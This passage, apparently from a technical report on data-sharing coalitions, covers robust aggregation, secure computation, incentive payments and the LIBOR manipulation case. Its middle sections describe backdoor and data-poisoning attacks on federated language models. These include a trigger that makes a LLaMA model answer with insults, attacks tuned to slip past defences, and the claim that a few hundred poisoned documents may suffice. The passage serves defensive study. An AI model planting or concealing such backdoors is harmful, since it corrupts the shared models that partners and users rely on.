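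These are worst cases, and a particular coalition may do better. Allouah and colleagues trained a simple regression model with three bad partners and seven honest ones, each of whom held a single, different data point. Training still succeeded against four known attacks. The server replaced each update with the average of its $n - f$ nearest updates, counting itself, a step from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), and then took the trimmed mean.

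In the earlier example, when E sends 9.0, mixing changes each of A to D's values to 1.05, the honest average, so the median is also 1.05. When E sends 1.2, the median after mixing is 1.125, which is further from the honest average than the median without mixing.

### Why five partners have less room than a thousand

Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule's robustness by its worst possible result. They take the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average, divide it by the variance of the honest updates, and look for the set of updates that makes this ratio largest. For every rule, the worst ratio $\kappa^*$ satisfies

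$$\kappa^* \ge \frac{f}{n-2f}$$

With one bad partner in five, the minimum is 1/3. Its square root is about 0.58, so any rule's output will, in some situation, miss the honest average by at least 0.58 standard deviations of the honest updates. The figure rises to 1.41 with two bad partners in five, but is only 0.03 with one bad device in a thousand.

The bound depends on the share of bad members, so it is the same for a thousand devices with 200 bad ones as for five partners with one bad one. But one partner in five can turn bad through a single decision by a ministry or company, whereas an outsider would have to take over 200 devices to reach the same share. An attacker who can register fake devices could reach it more easily. In a coalition of five, even one bad member makes up 20% of the membership.

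Krum hardly benefits from having more partners, because it always outputs one member's update. Bareilles and colleagues' lower bound for Krum is 1 with five partners and still about 1 with a thousand, assuming one bad member in each case. Multi-Krum does benefit, and if it averages all but $f$ of the updates, their upper bound on the ratio falls from about 4.4 with five partners to 1.1 with a thousand.

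Robust rules can discard useful information even when nobody cheats. If E is the honest hospital with the unusual disease, the median is 1.0 and E's value has no effect on it. The coalition may have admitted E because the others lack such cases, yet the rule throws away much of what the model could learn from E's data. Before adopting a robust rule, A to E should train a trial model with it and compare its accuracy on each partner's own data with that of a plainly averaged model. A sharp drop for one partner would mean the rule treats that partner as an outlier.

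Punishing outliers is riskier than ignoring them for a round. Abed and colleagues point out that when members expel an honest hospital, they lose its data. PoCQ therefore suspends members only temporarily for statistical oddities and removes them permanently only for misconduct that other members can prove. Small committees of members vote on each update and publish the numbers behind every vote, so any other member can recompute them and expose a committee member who votes down a rival's honest work.

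### Voting between separately trained models

Partners can avoid combining updates by training separate models and having them vote on predictions. In *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022), each data owner sets aside some of its records for testing and trains a model on the rest. It then splits the model and the test records into pieces that reveal nothing on their own, and sends the pieces to several servers. The servers use MPC to test every model on everyone's test records without seeing the models or the records. They exclude models that score below an agreed threshold, and the remaining models vote on each new case.

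Even if E completely corrupts its own model, it still has only one vote. Chaudhari and colleagues tested backdoor attacks on the task of telling handwritten ones from sevens. When they trained a single model on everyone's data under ordinary MPC, one poisoned owner out of 20 was enough to plant a backdoor that worked every time. With SafeNet, the backdoor never worked, even with nine poisoned owners.

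On a harder task with ten types of clothing and ten owners, one poisoned owner's backdoor succeeded 100% of the time in the single model and never in SafeNet. Accuracy on ordinary images was about 84% for both. Targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants wrong answers on a few chosen images, were harder to stop. When the attacker chose images that were already difficult to classify, the attack succeeded on 32% of them, because the honest models disagreed and a single vote could decide the outcome.

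SafeNet can also issue a certificate for each answer. Suppose the winning answer has $c_1$ votes and the runner-up has $c_2$. Each corrupted model that switches from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two. The result therefore survives any $k$ corrupted models if

$$c_1 - c_2 > 2k$$

If the five partners' models vote 4 to 1, the answer survives one corrupted model, because switching one vote would only make it 3 to 2. If the vote is 3 to 2, the certificate does not cover even one corrupted model, since one switched vote reverses the result. A unanimous vote survives two corrupted models.

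If A sees a 4 to 1 result and believes that at most one partner is corrupt, it can be sure that a vote among five honest models would have given the same answer. This holds for any attack by the corrupt partner, including those nobody has thought of yet. Chaudhari and colleagues cite a proof that some backdoors escape every possible detector, which is a good reason to prefer a defence that does not depend on detection.

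However, a certificate does not show that the answer is right. If only E has seen a rare disease, E's model may recognise it while the other four models vote for something common. The coalition would then get a wrong answer by 4 votes to 1, with a certificate that no single cheat could have changed it.

Majority voting is also less reliable when there are few models. Suppose each honest model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and errs independently of the others. Five honest models voting together are right 99.1% of the time. If one of the five always votes for the wrong answer, accuracy falls to 94.8%. If two do, it falls to 72.9%, and A would do better using its own model alone. With a thousand models, of which 400 always vote for the wrong answer, the majority is still right almost every time. Real models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so these figures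 are optimistic for both groups.

Each model also learns from only one owner's data, which gives up much of the benefit of pooling. In SafeNet's tests, voting nearly always recovered most of this loss. On a standard set of small photographs, accuracy was 54.0% for a single owner's model, 62.8% for the vote, and 65% for a model trained on the combined data. But the vote was both correct and certified against one poisoned owner on only 51.9% of images, and against two on 39.8%. Accuracy also falls when the owners' data are very uneven, but the owners can measure this by scoring the vote on the shared test records before relying on it.

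Voting works for diagnoses, fraud flags and other questions with a fixed list of answers. It is hard to apply to free text, since five language models will rarely write the same sentence. Partners who want a shared language model will probably have to combine their updates instead.

### Defences for federated language models

Bad updates are harder to spot in language models because, even with LoRA, an update to a model of 7 billion parameters can contain almost 17 million numbers, and honest updates vary a lot. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier defences, FLAME and FreqFed, which group similar updates and drop the ones that do not fit. On average, each dropped about half of the honest updates, and both caught fewer than half of the bad ones in every test. Dropping honest updates can make an attack stronger, because the bad updates that remain then have more weight.

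FedGraph starts from the observation that partners who plant the same backdoor share a goal, so their updates resemble each other more than honest updates do. The server links any two partners whose updates point in nearly the same direction. It describes each partner by its position in the resulting network, such as how many links it has and how often it connects other partners. It then looks for a group containing more than half of the partners and gives everyone outside that group zero weight.

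Chen and colleagues tested FedGraph with ten partners, including four malicious ones that had each poisoned half of their data. In one scenario, a trigger made a LLaMA model answer with insults. Five kinds of trigger worked between 44% and 92% of the time without a defence, but never worked with FedGraph. The method caught 95.5% of malicious updates on average in this scenario and wrongly dropped 2.3% of honest ones.

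Other results were less clear. When attackers tried to make the LLaMA model misjudge whether film reviews were positive, the defence reduced their success rate from 67–74% to 37–46%. Much of the remaining success was ordinary error, since the defended model was wrong about as often without the trigger. Chen and colleagues did not compare the defended model with one trained without any attack, so the defence's effect on accuracy is unknown.

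FedGraph detects the least in the setting closest to E's. When only one of the ten partners was malicious, it had no accomplice to resemble, and the method caught it only 30% to 40% of the time. The backdoor still almost never worked, but a lone attacker succeeded only about 10% of the time on average even without a defence. E would have twice the weight of a single partner in that test. With three malicious partners, the defence did almost nothing to stop one kind of trigger, which succeeded 34% of the time with the defence and 31% without it.

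*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which every partner is honest but some of their data is poisoned. Companies that collect users' conversations or buy datasets may all pick up the same poisoned records. Each partner's update then carries a little of the backdoor, so none stands out. With 25 partners and 10% of their data poisoned, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time in at least 12 of 16 tests against each of Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, and in eight against FoundationFL, a defence from 2025.

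ProtegoFed looks for poisoned records rather than bad partners. Before training starts, each partner computes the gradient that each of its records would produce in one small part of the model. It then breaks these gradients into frequencies, as an audio program does with sound, because backdoors tend to show up in the low frequencies. The partner groups its records by this pattern and sends the server only the centre of the largest group. The server combines the centres into a global one and sends it back, and each partner keeps the records that fall into the same group as the global centre. This helps a partner whose data is mostly poisoned, because it would otherwise keep its largest group, which is the wrong one.

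The method found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned records and reduced the attack's success to zero in all 16 tests. On clean data, it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. It would help a careless partner, but its weakness in a coalition is that each partner filters its own data, so a dishonest one could skip the step.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a case where 40% of the partners were malicious, refused to filter their data and sent misleading centres to the server. The honest partners still found over 99% of their own poisoned records, but the attack worked about 40% of the time because the malicious partners' updates went into the model. Adding FreqFed to screen the updates brought the success rate back to zero. FreqFed alone had barely any effect in this test, probably because the honest partners' updates also carried the backdoor.

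| Defence and task | Malicious partners | Attack success without defence | Attack success with defence | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNet, clothing images | 1 of 10 | 100% | 0% | About 84% with or without it |
| FedGraph, insults | 4 of 10 | 44–92% | 0% | No comparison with an unattacked model |
| FedGraph, film reviews | 4 of 10 | 67–74% | 37–46% | No comparison with an unattacked model |
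| ProtegoFed, question answering | None, but 10% of the data is poisoned | 21–99.9% | 0% | Less than 1 point lower on clean data |

*FedGraph rows are for the LLaMA model*

The figures do not show which defence is best, because the tests used different tasks, attacks and numbers of partners. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) finds the same inconsistency throughout the field and warns that it makes methods hard to assess for real use. None of these tests used a coalition as small as five.

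Simpler remedies did badly in Chen and colleagues' tests. Giving less weight to updates far from the rest still let the insult attack succeed 47% to 91% of the time. Adding a lot of random noise to the updates stopped every attack but made the model write gibberish.

### Adversaries who know the defence

Most of these tests used attacks that were not designed to beat the particular defence being tested. A partner that sat on the committee that chose the defence knows how it works and can keep its updates within the range of honest ones. Abed and colleagues list several published attacks that do this. The most effective versions require access to the other partners' updates, so a design that shows each member only a few of those updates gives an attacker less information to use.

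Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker can hide from FedGraph by using fewer partners or poisoning less data, but that this weakens the backdoor. The attacker can multiply its update to compensate, but doubling the update made the whole model produce nonsense, which everyone would notice. Zhao and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they built poisoned records to look clean to ProtegoFed. The share of poisoned records it found fell to 62%, but the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time even without a defence.

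These results are only partly reassuring, because in both cases the people who designed the defence also designed the attack on it. An outside team with more time might find a backdoor that is both quiet and effective. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents can be enough, so an attacker may not need to poison much data. E can also work slowly, since it takes part in every round and can check the shared model after each one to see whether its backdoor is working.

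SafeNet's certificate is less exposed to this problem because it depends on how many models are corrupt, not on what they do. An attacker who knows the system will concentrate on close cases, where one vote can change the result. Five hospitals could show the vote margin next to every diagnosis and send each 3-to-2 result to a doctor.

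## Telling deliberate slant from honest difference

Limiting E's weight does not help partners A to D determine whether E is cheating or just has unusual data, and the server can receive the same updates in both cases. Fabrication is easier to prove than slant, because one record of an event that never happened is enough, while slanted data may contain only true records.

Suppose border guards logged 10,000 incidents over ten years, and each side fired first in half of them. E contributes 2,000 of these records, and in 1,800 of them its neighbour fired first. An investigation would find every record accurate, but a model trained on them would learn that the neighbour starts 90% of incidents. The slant comes from leaving out the other 8,000 records, which the other partners may never have seen.

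Honest data can mislead in the same way. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (Liao, Li and Nadkarni, 2024) describes a skin-cancer model that treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of melanoma, because most images of malignant lesions contained one. Presumably doctors measured the lesions that worried them, and nobody chose the images to deceive. A lopsided selection is therefore a reason to ask E questions, but not proof of bad intent.

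### Tests for slanted data

The partners can first collect a reference set together and compare E's data with it. Suppose the set contains 400 border incidents, and the neighbour fired first in 50% of them. A random sample of that size will usually be within five percentage points of the true share, so E's figure of 90% stands out. A slant from 50% to 53% would not stand out, and reducing the margin of error to three points would take about 1,070 incidents.

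This comparison assumes that the reference set covers the same population as E's records and that E had no say in what went into it. An honest cancer centre would fail the comparison, because a far larger share of its patients have malignant tumours than at a general hospital. The partners can correct for this by comparing only similar patients. But the more finely they divide the data, the fewer reference cases remain in each group, and E can always claim that its cases belong to a group of their own.

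Overlapping collection, in which two partners record the same events independently, gives more direct evidence of omission. Suppose D and E both watch one stretch of border. D logs 500 incidents there, and each side fired first in 250 of them. E's data includes 220 of the incidents in which the neighbour fired first, but only 80 of those in which E's own side did. A to D can then ask E about the 170 specific incidents it left out in which its own side fired first.

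Here the partners have to assume that D is honest, that both could see the same events, and that neither copied from the other or from a common source, as happened with the Niger reports. E could be honest and still fail if its cameras face the neighbour and miss much of what its own soldiers do. In that case, they should miss about as much on days when nothing politically awkward happened.

A blind relabelling test checks the labels instead of the selection. The coalition takes a random sample of records from every partner, removes the labels and any sign of who supplied each record, and has specialists label them again. The direction of the disagreements matters more than their number. If the specialists disagree with 100 of E's labels and the errors are accidental, about 50 of those labels should favour E. Chance would rarely push that number above 60, so 80 would point to a systematic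 cause.

The difference may still be innocent. E's staff might follow a manual that tells them to call doubtful lesions malignant, or they might know more than the specialists. A hospital that labels its scans from biopsy results will often disagree with people who see only the scans, and will usually be right. The test works only if the record contains enough information to judge the label.

Finally, the coalition can retrain the model without E and see which outputs move. For a test question $x$, E's effect is

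$$\delta_E(x) = f_{ABCDE}(x) - f_{ABCD}(x)$$

where $f$ is the model's output and the letters show whose data it learned from. Suppose the full model blames the neighbour in 62% of ambiguous incidents and the model without E does so in 51%. If leaving out any other partner changes the figure by at most two points, and leaving out E hardly changes answers about other borders, E's data is pushing the model in a direction that suits E.

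With five partners, this comparison takes six training runs, and several times that if the coalition repeats each run to measure random variation. Repeats are worthwhile because an effect can be strong in one run and weak in the next, as in Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment. For tracing faults after deployment, there are approximations that take less computation. The test works only if the questions cover the slanted subject and no other partner holds copies of E's records, since those copies would preserve the effect after E's data was removed.

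An honest hospital with the only cases of a rare disease would do very badly on this test, because removing its data would change every answer about that disease. Retraining measures how much E's data matters but can't show whether the change is an improvement. A to D should therefore use it to choose which subjects to check, then check them with overlapping collection, the only one of these tests that can identify a missing record.

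### How interested banks moved LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was a benchmark interest rate that set payments on loans, mortgages and hundreds of trillions of dollars of derivatives. Each bank on a panel submitted the rate at which it thought it could borrow from other banks that morning. For the dollar rate, according to the Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012) on Barclays, the panel had 16 banks until February 2011. The calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the other eight:

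$$\text{LIBOR} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=5}^{12} x_{(k)}$$

Here $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest submission. This is a trimmed mean, which should have made a single bank's lies nearly harmless. But many of the banks also traded derivatives whose value depended on the result.

Suppose the 16 submissions run from 4.86% to 5.01% in steps of one basis point (0.01 percentage points). The middle eight run from 4.90% to 4.97% and average 4.935%. The bank that would honestly submit 4.97% has a trading position that gains $2 million for each basis point LIBOR falls.

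| Bank submits | LIBOR | Change in basis points | Trading gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.97% (honest) | 4.935% | 0 | 0 |
| 4.96% | 4.93375% | −0.125 | $250,000 |
| 4.93% | 4.930% | −0.5 | $1 million |
| 4.89% | 4.925% | −1 | $2 million |
| 4.00% | 4.925% | −1 | $2 million |
| 5.10% | 4.93625% | +0.125 | −$250,000 |

Trimming limits the effect of the absurd 4.00% submission, which moves LIBOR no further than 4.89% does. But a dropped submission still has an effect, because another bank's lower figure replaces it in the middle eight. Barclays' traders understood this, and two of them told the bank's submitters that they wanted its figure "kicked out" of the average.

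The $2 million position is realistic. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012) on the Swiss bank UBS describes a Tokyo trader who had that much at stake per basis point on some days. In February 2009, a broker acting for him persuaded another bank to lower its three-month yen submission from 0.65% to 0.64%, which lowered the published rate. If both figures fell within the middle eight submissions, the rate dropped by an eighth of a basis point.

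In March 2009 the trader also asked a broker to influence the submissions of nine of the 16 banks on the yen panel. Six of them lowered their one-month submissions that day, and the published rate fell by a full basis point. Some may have had their own reasons, but a rule that drops the four highest and four lowest submissions cannot guarantee a sound result when six banks push the same way. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012) on Barclays likewise says that banks were more likely to affect the published rate when they coordinated.

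Most of the false submissions were hard to tell from honest ones. One Barclays submitter usually moved his figure by only one or two basis points, and believed the bank could still have borrowed at the rate he gave. At UBS, a submitter whose "unbiased contribution" would have been 0.69% put in 0.67% for the trader but refused to go seven basis points "away from the truth", for fear of getting the bank banned. E will probably show A to D similar restraint if it wants to remain a member.

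The Financial Services Authority exposed the pattern at Barclays by comparing the bank's dollar LIBOR submissions with 111 requests from its traders. The submissions matched the requests about 70% of the time and went against them 14% of the time. The rest were unclear. The regulator could make this comparison only because the traders had put their requests in writing.

A coalition is unlikely to see E's internal emails, but it can check whether E's data changes with E's interests. Honest but unusual data should stay unusual whatever its owner stands to gain, whereas slanted data will tend to change when the owner's interests do. In November 2006, UBS's six-month yen submission went from among the lowest figures counted in the average to the highest on the panel immediately after the trader asked for a high rate, and it stayed there until the day he had named. If partners had to declare their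 interests in advance, A to D could look for similar jumps after an election, a border dispute or a product launch. The method is weaker against a partner that changes its data gradually, and the UBS trader sometimes asked for small steps to avoid detection.

Even written requests for favourable figures may not prove dishonesty in court. In July 2025, the UK Supreme Court quashed the jury convictions of two traders, Tom Hayes and Carlo Palombo, for conspiring to manipulate LIBOR and its euro equivalent (*R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)*, 2025). Hayes admitted trying to get submitters to choose helpful figures, but said he had wanted them to stay within the range of rates at which the bank could genuinely borrow. The trial judge had told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission influenced by trading advantage could not be honest. The Supreme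 Court held that the jury should have decided whether the figure reflected the submitter's real opinion, though it saw "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted.

A coalition can avoid much of this difficulty by writing a selection rule before anyone collects data, for example that each partner must contribute every incident its guards logged between two dates. A to D would then have to prove only that E left out records the rule covered, not why. The rule should also keep people with a stake in the result from influencing the selection. UBS took its LIBOR submissions away from derivatives traders in September 2009, but still let them enter their views in a spreadsheet that the new submitters consulted.

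### Charging partners whose data stands out

Instead of proving that E lied, the coalition can try to make lying unprofitable. Dorner and colleagues, whose game of competitors gives each player a reason to increase the others' errors, propose that each player pay

$$p_i = C\,\lVert m^i - \bar m \rVert^2 \;-\; \frac{C}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \lVert m^j - \bar m \rVert^2$$

Here $m^i$ is what player $i$ reports, $\bar m$ is the average of all $N$ reports, and $C$ sets the size of the penalty. The first term is a fine for being far from the average, and the second is the player's share of everyone else's fines. The payments always add up to zero, so the server neither makes nor loses money.

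In the earlier example, the true average was 50, E reported 60, and A to D were left with an estimate of 52. Their squared error of 4 is E's gain. E's report is 8 away from the average and each of the others is 2 away, so E pays $64C - 4C$, or $60C$. Cheating is unprofitable if $60C$ is greater than 4, which means that $C$ must be above 1/15. This agrees with the general condition that Dorner and colleagues prove:

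$$C > \frac{1}{(N-1)^2 - 1}$$

With $C$ at 0.1, E pays 6 to gain 4, and A to D receive 1.50 each.

If E is honest and its patients really do average 60, it still reports 60, the server still returns 52, and E pays the same 6. Dorner and colleagues warn that this may keep away members who expect to be outliers, even though their data can be crucial to a model that works for everyone. They recommend keeping $C$ as low as possible and using the scheme only where a common data distribution is plausible.

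Collusion is another weakness. If C, D and E all falsely report 60, the average becomes 56, which is closer to their reports than to A's and B's. A and B would each pay $15C$, and each colluder would receive $10C$.

In experiments with handwriting and Twitter data, a large enough penalty meant players did best by adding almost no noise to their updates, while most honest players paid little. Switching from the mean to the median was not enough by itself, because players could add more noise and do as much damage as before. But the proof for training over many rounds covers only random noise, not a steady push in one direction, so it offers A to D little protection against slanting.

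### Paying for data that predicts other data

The penalty builds on peer prediction, a method for rewarding honest reports when nobody knows the right answer. According to Dorner and colleagues, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 for online ratings. Their method pays a rater according to how well the rating helps predict what other raters say, which is better than paying people to agree.

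Suppose a disease affects either half of all patients or one in ten, and the hospitals consider the two rates equally likely. E examines a patient and finds the disease. The higher rate is now more likely, but the chance that A's next patient has the disease is still only 43%. If the coalition paid for matching answers, E would do better to falsely report that its patient was healthy.

Under peer prediction, the coalition uses E's report to forecast A's. It puts the chance that A reports the disease at 43% if E reports it and 24% if E does not, and E earns more when the forecast's squared error is smaller. When E finds the disease, reporting truthfully gives an expected error of 0.246, against 0.282 for lying, so E should tell the truth even though A will probably report the opposite.

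This assumes that the hospitals agree on the starting probabilities and that A is honest. Dorner and colleagues cite a proof that peer prediction brings out what participants know in common rather than the truth. They also cite an experiment in which people settled on dishonest strategies although an honest equilibrium existed.

Pressure to agree can also make honest outliers misreport, as it did at Barclays during the financial crisis. In 2007 the press took the bank's high LIBOR submissions as a sign that it was in trouble. Managers then told submitters to stay closer to the other banks, and Barclays often submitted rates below what it believed to be correct. One manager told the British Bankers' Association, which published LIBOR, that the other banks' rates were also too low and that none of them would break from the group. Paying for agreement could likewise give an unusual hospital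 a reason to drop its unusual cases.

Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, extend the idea from single answers to whole datasets. In their practical version, partner $i$ receives the penalty

$$L_i = \bigl(F_{Y_i,W_i}(T_i) - F_{Z_i}(T_i)\bigr)^2$$

The coalition takes one value $T_i$ from the other partners' data, such as a tumour size of 12 mm. It splits the rest of their data into $W_i$, which it adds to partner $i$'s submission $Y_i$, and $Z_i$, which it keeps for comparison. $F$ is the share of values in a set that are no larger than $T_i$, and the penalty is the squared difference between $F$ for the combined set and $F$ for $Z_i$. If 55% of the tumours in the combined set and 40% of those in $Z_i$ are 12 mm or smaller, the penalty is 0.15², or 0.0225. For text and images, a neural network first turns each record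 into a list of numbers, and the method averages the penalty over those numbers.

Clinton and colleagues tested this with a partner that doubled its dataset by adding fakes from a generative model. The average penalty rose from 0.00003 to 0.0005 when the partner had 2,500 genuine sentences, and from 0.0002 to 0.0032 when it had about 1,000 genuine photographs of flowers. The coalition can use such a score without money by giving partners with lower penalties access to more of the shared data.

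The scheme is promising against padding with fake records, but it assumes that everyone's data comes from the same distribution, and A to D cannot assume this about E. It also guarantees only that lying cannot reduce a partner's expected penalty by more than a small amount, and that amount is as large as the upper limit on an honest partner's entire expected penalty. Another version makes honesty exactly optimal, but the coalition must specify in advance how likely each possible distribution is.

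All these schemes make honesty the best choice only while enough of the other contributors are honest. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that this dependence is hard to avoid. If a payment rule gives every contributor a strategy that is best whatever the others do, that strategy is to collect no data, because when nobody else has collected any, there is no genuine data to check a contributor's claims against. A rule that relies on the others' honesty can work, but at least two contributors must then collect data so that one's can be checked against the other's, even if one contributor could collect it all more cheaply.

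*Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) considers whether partners will truthfully report how much data they are willing to collect. Honest reporting is an equilibrium in two of its three models. In the third, a partner can benefit by understating its willingness so that others collect more, then collecting more than it promised. These results concern only the amount of data, so a partner could deliver everything it promised and still slant the records.

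### Payment by Shapley value

A coalition can also pay for usefulness instead of agreement. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a joint gain according to what each member adds, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

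$N$ is the set of all $n$ partners, and $S$ is any group that does not include partner $i$. The value $v(S)$ is how well a model trained on that group's data performs, so the term in square brackets is the improvement when $i$ joins $S$. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose hospitals A and B have similar patients, and hospital E has different ones. A model scores 12 points above a baseline when trained on data from A or B alone, and 6 points above it when trained on data from E alone. The gain is 15 points with A and B together, 18 with either of them and E, and 21 with all three.

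| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | E adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, E | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| A, E, B | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| B, A, E | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| B, E, A | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| E, A, B | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| E, B, A | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| **Average** | **7.5** | **7.5** | **6** |

Retraining without A would lower the score by only 3 points, because B's data covers most of what A's does. The Shapley value is fairer to A and B because it also counts the orders in which each joins first. E also does well under it, whereas a scheme that paid partners for agreement might have fined E for having different patients.

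But the result depends on the test that defines $v$. If the test contains none of E's kind of patients, E may earn nothing. If E helps to write the test, E could earn more from slanted data than from honest data, because the slant would raise the test score. The best protection is a jointly collected reference set, which the coalition must keep secret from everyone who supplies training data.

Partners can also exploit the formula. If A enrolled a subsidiary with a copy of its own data, the two would receive 9 points between them and B's share would fall to 6. The calculation also takes a lot of computation because it requires a model for every possible group, which is 31 for five partners and more than a million for twenty.

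### Gains outside the coalition

Dorner and colleagues' penalty offsets what E gains from the other players' errors, but it does not account for money E makes on financial markets or land E hopes to win in a border negotiation.

Suppose that E also gains 2 from outside for every unit by which it raises the shared average, much as a LIBOR trader gained from each basis point. With $C$ at 0.1, E gains 4 from the others' errors and 4 from outside by reporting 60 instead of 50, but its penalty is only 6, so honesty is no longer its best choice. Raising $C$ to 1 reduces E's most profitable exaggeration from 10 to about 0.36, but no value of $C$ brings it to zero. The penalty grows with the square of the lie while the outside gain grows in proportion to it, so a small enough lie is always profitable. Raising $C$ to 1 would also increase the penalty for an honest hospital whose patients really average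 60 from 6 to 60.

A partner with large outside gains may not need the shared model. Dorner and colleagues also propose a mechanism without payments, in which the server sends less accurate results to players whose reports look suspicious. They later found that their proof failed for players that rely only on their own data. Such players lose nothing when the server sends them noise, so they can distort their reports without limit. The corrected theorem assumes there are no such players, but a state that joined only to influence its neighbours' models would be one.

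In the LIBOR case, regulators with access to the banks' messages eventually imposed the missing penalty, and Barclays alone paid the British regulator £59.5 million. A coalition of states has no regulator above it and may never learn what E stood to gain. It would do better to use a second source for any subject in which E has a stake, even if that costs more, because this reduces what E can gain by slanting its data.

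## Testing data that must stay secret

Most tests for slanted data require someone to read E's records, and robust aggregation requires a server that can see E's update. In many coalitions, privacy law and secure aggregation rule out both. E can instead use cryptography to prove that its hidden update or dataset passes an agreed test. Such proofs are practical for simple tests on small models, but E can still pass the tests with false data.

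### How masks hide an update

Suppose A, B and E hold one-number updates of 10, 11 and 90. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 40 for A and B, 25 for A and E, and 70 for B and E. The alphabetically first partner in each pair adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it. Results wrap around at 1,000, as hours on a clock do at 12, so −5 becomes 995.

| Partner | Update | Masks | Number sent to the server |
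|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +40 +25 | 75 |
| B | 11 | −40 +70 | 41 |
| E | 90 | −25 −70 | 995 |
| **Sum** | **111** | **0** | **1,111, which wraps round to 111** |

In general, partner $i$ sends

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{j>i} r_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} r_{ij} \pmod q$$

where $x_i$ is its update, $r_{ij}$ is the mask it shares with partner $j$, and $q$ is the number at which the arithmetic wraps round. Every mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum is correct.

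The median of the three real updates is 11, so using it would have made E's 90 harmless. But the server only has 41, 75 and 995, whose median, 75, is meaningless. It can compute the average of the updates, 37, although E's 90 has ruined that result.

E can also spoil the total by using a wrong mask. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) notes that the original secure-aggregation protocol protects the privacy of the updates but does not ensure that the sum is correct. The privacy protection is also incomplete. *SRATTA* (2023) presents an attack that, under certain conditions, recovers individual training records from the combined models alone and works out which came from the same partner.

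### Computing on shares

Masks are enough for adding updates, but training also involves multiplication. Most MPC systems therefore use secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined.

Suppose A wants to hide the number 12 from three servers, using arithmetic that wraps round at 100. It picks two random pieces, 45 and 80, and makes the third 87, because 45 + 80 + 87 is 212, which wraps round to 12. Each server gets one piece. Any two pieces together reveal nothing about A's number, since the third could be anything. B splits 30 into 61, 22 and 47 in the same way. Each server adds its two pieces, giving 6, 2 and 34, which sum to the correct total, 42.

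To multiply, the servers have to exchange messages. Liao and colleagues describe the usual method, which relies on random numbers $u$ and $v$ and their product, all shared among the servers in advance. To multiply $a$ by $b$, the servers reveal only the differences $e = a - u$ and $f = b - v$, which look random to anyone who does not know $u$ and $v$. Then

$$ab = ef + ev + fu + uv$$

If $a$ is 6, $b$ is 7, $u$ is 2 and $v$ is 3, then $a - u$ and $b - v$ are both 4, and the sum is 16 + 12 + 8 + 6, or 42. Each server can compute its own piece of this sum, so nobody sees 6, 7 or 42.

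Comparing two hidden numbers is even harder, and designers sometimes change the model to avoid difficult steps. SecureML, an early system described by Liao and colleagues, replaces the smooth S-shaped curve in logistic regression with three straight lines.

### How many partners must be honest

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two families of MPC protocols. One needs an honest majority, so a coalition of five is safe if at most two members collude. The other needs only one honest party, so A's data stays secret even if B, C, D and E all collude. Honest-majority protocols are often much faster.

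Many of them use a form of secret sharing invented by Adi Shamir. To share the number 7, A chooses a line that has the value 7 at zero, for example $7 + 3x$, and gives the five partners its values at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 13, 16, 19 and 22. Any two partners can reconstruct the line and recover the 7. A single partner learns nothing, provided that A picked the slope at random and used modular arithmetic. If A uses a randomly chosen parabola instead of a line, three partners are needed to recover the secret, so two colluders learn nothing.

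The spare shares also let the coalition detect false ones. If E reports 99 instead of 22, the other four points still lie on one line, so the coalition can recover the 7 and see that E's share is wrong. Protocols that need only one honest party can't rely on an honest majority to do this. Practical training protocols of either kind usually guarantee only that honest parties will stop if someone cheats, so E could halt the training.

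Five states should not rely on protocols that assume an honest majority if three of them might form a bloc. Five hospitals with no reason to collude could reasonably choose those protocols because they are faster. Neither kind of protocol protects against bad data, because MPC computes correctly on whatever the partners enter, including poisoned records like those in the SafeNet experiments.

### Proving that a hidden number is in range

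To prove that a hidden number satisfies a rule, a partner first sends a commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes the number without revealing it. The partner then sends a zero-knowledge proof that the committed number satisfies the rule. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) uses an old result about square numbers in such proofs.

Suppose every number in an update must be between 0 and 10, and E's number $x$ is 7. The product $x(10 - x)$ is 21. It is never negative for a number in the range and always negative for a whole number outside it. Multiplying by 4 and adding 1 gives 85, and any positive whole number of this form is the sum of three squares. E therefore looks for $u$, $v$ and $w$ such that

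$$4x(10-x) + 1 = u^2 + v^2 + w^2$$

Here 9, 2 and 0 work, because 81 + 4 + 0 is 85. If E's number were 12, the left side would be −95, and squares can't add up to a negative number. E commits to $x$, $u$, $v$ and $w$ and proves, without revealing any of them, that the equation holds. It must also prove that none of the numbers is large enough to wrap round, since −95 would otherwise be the same as a large positive number.

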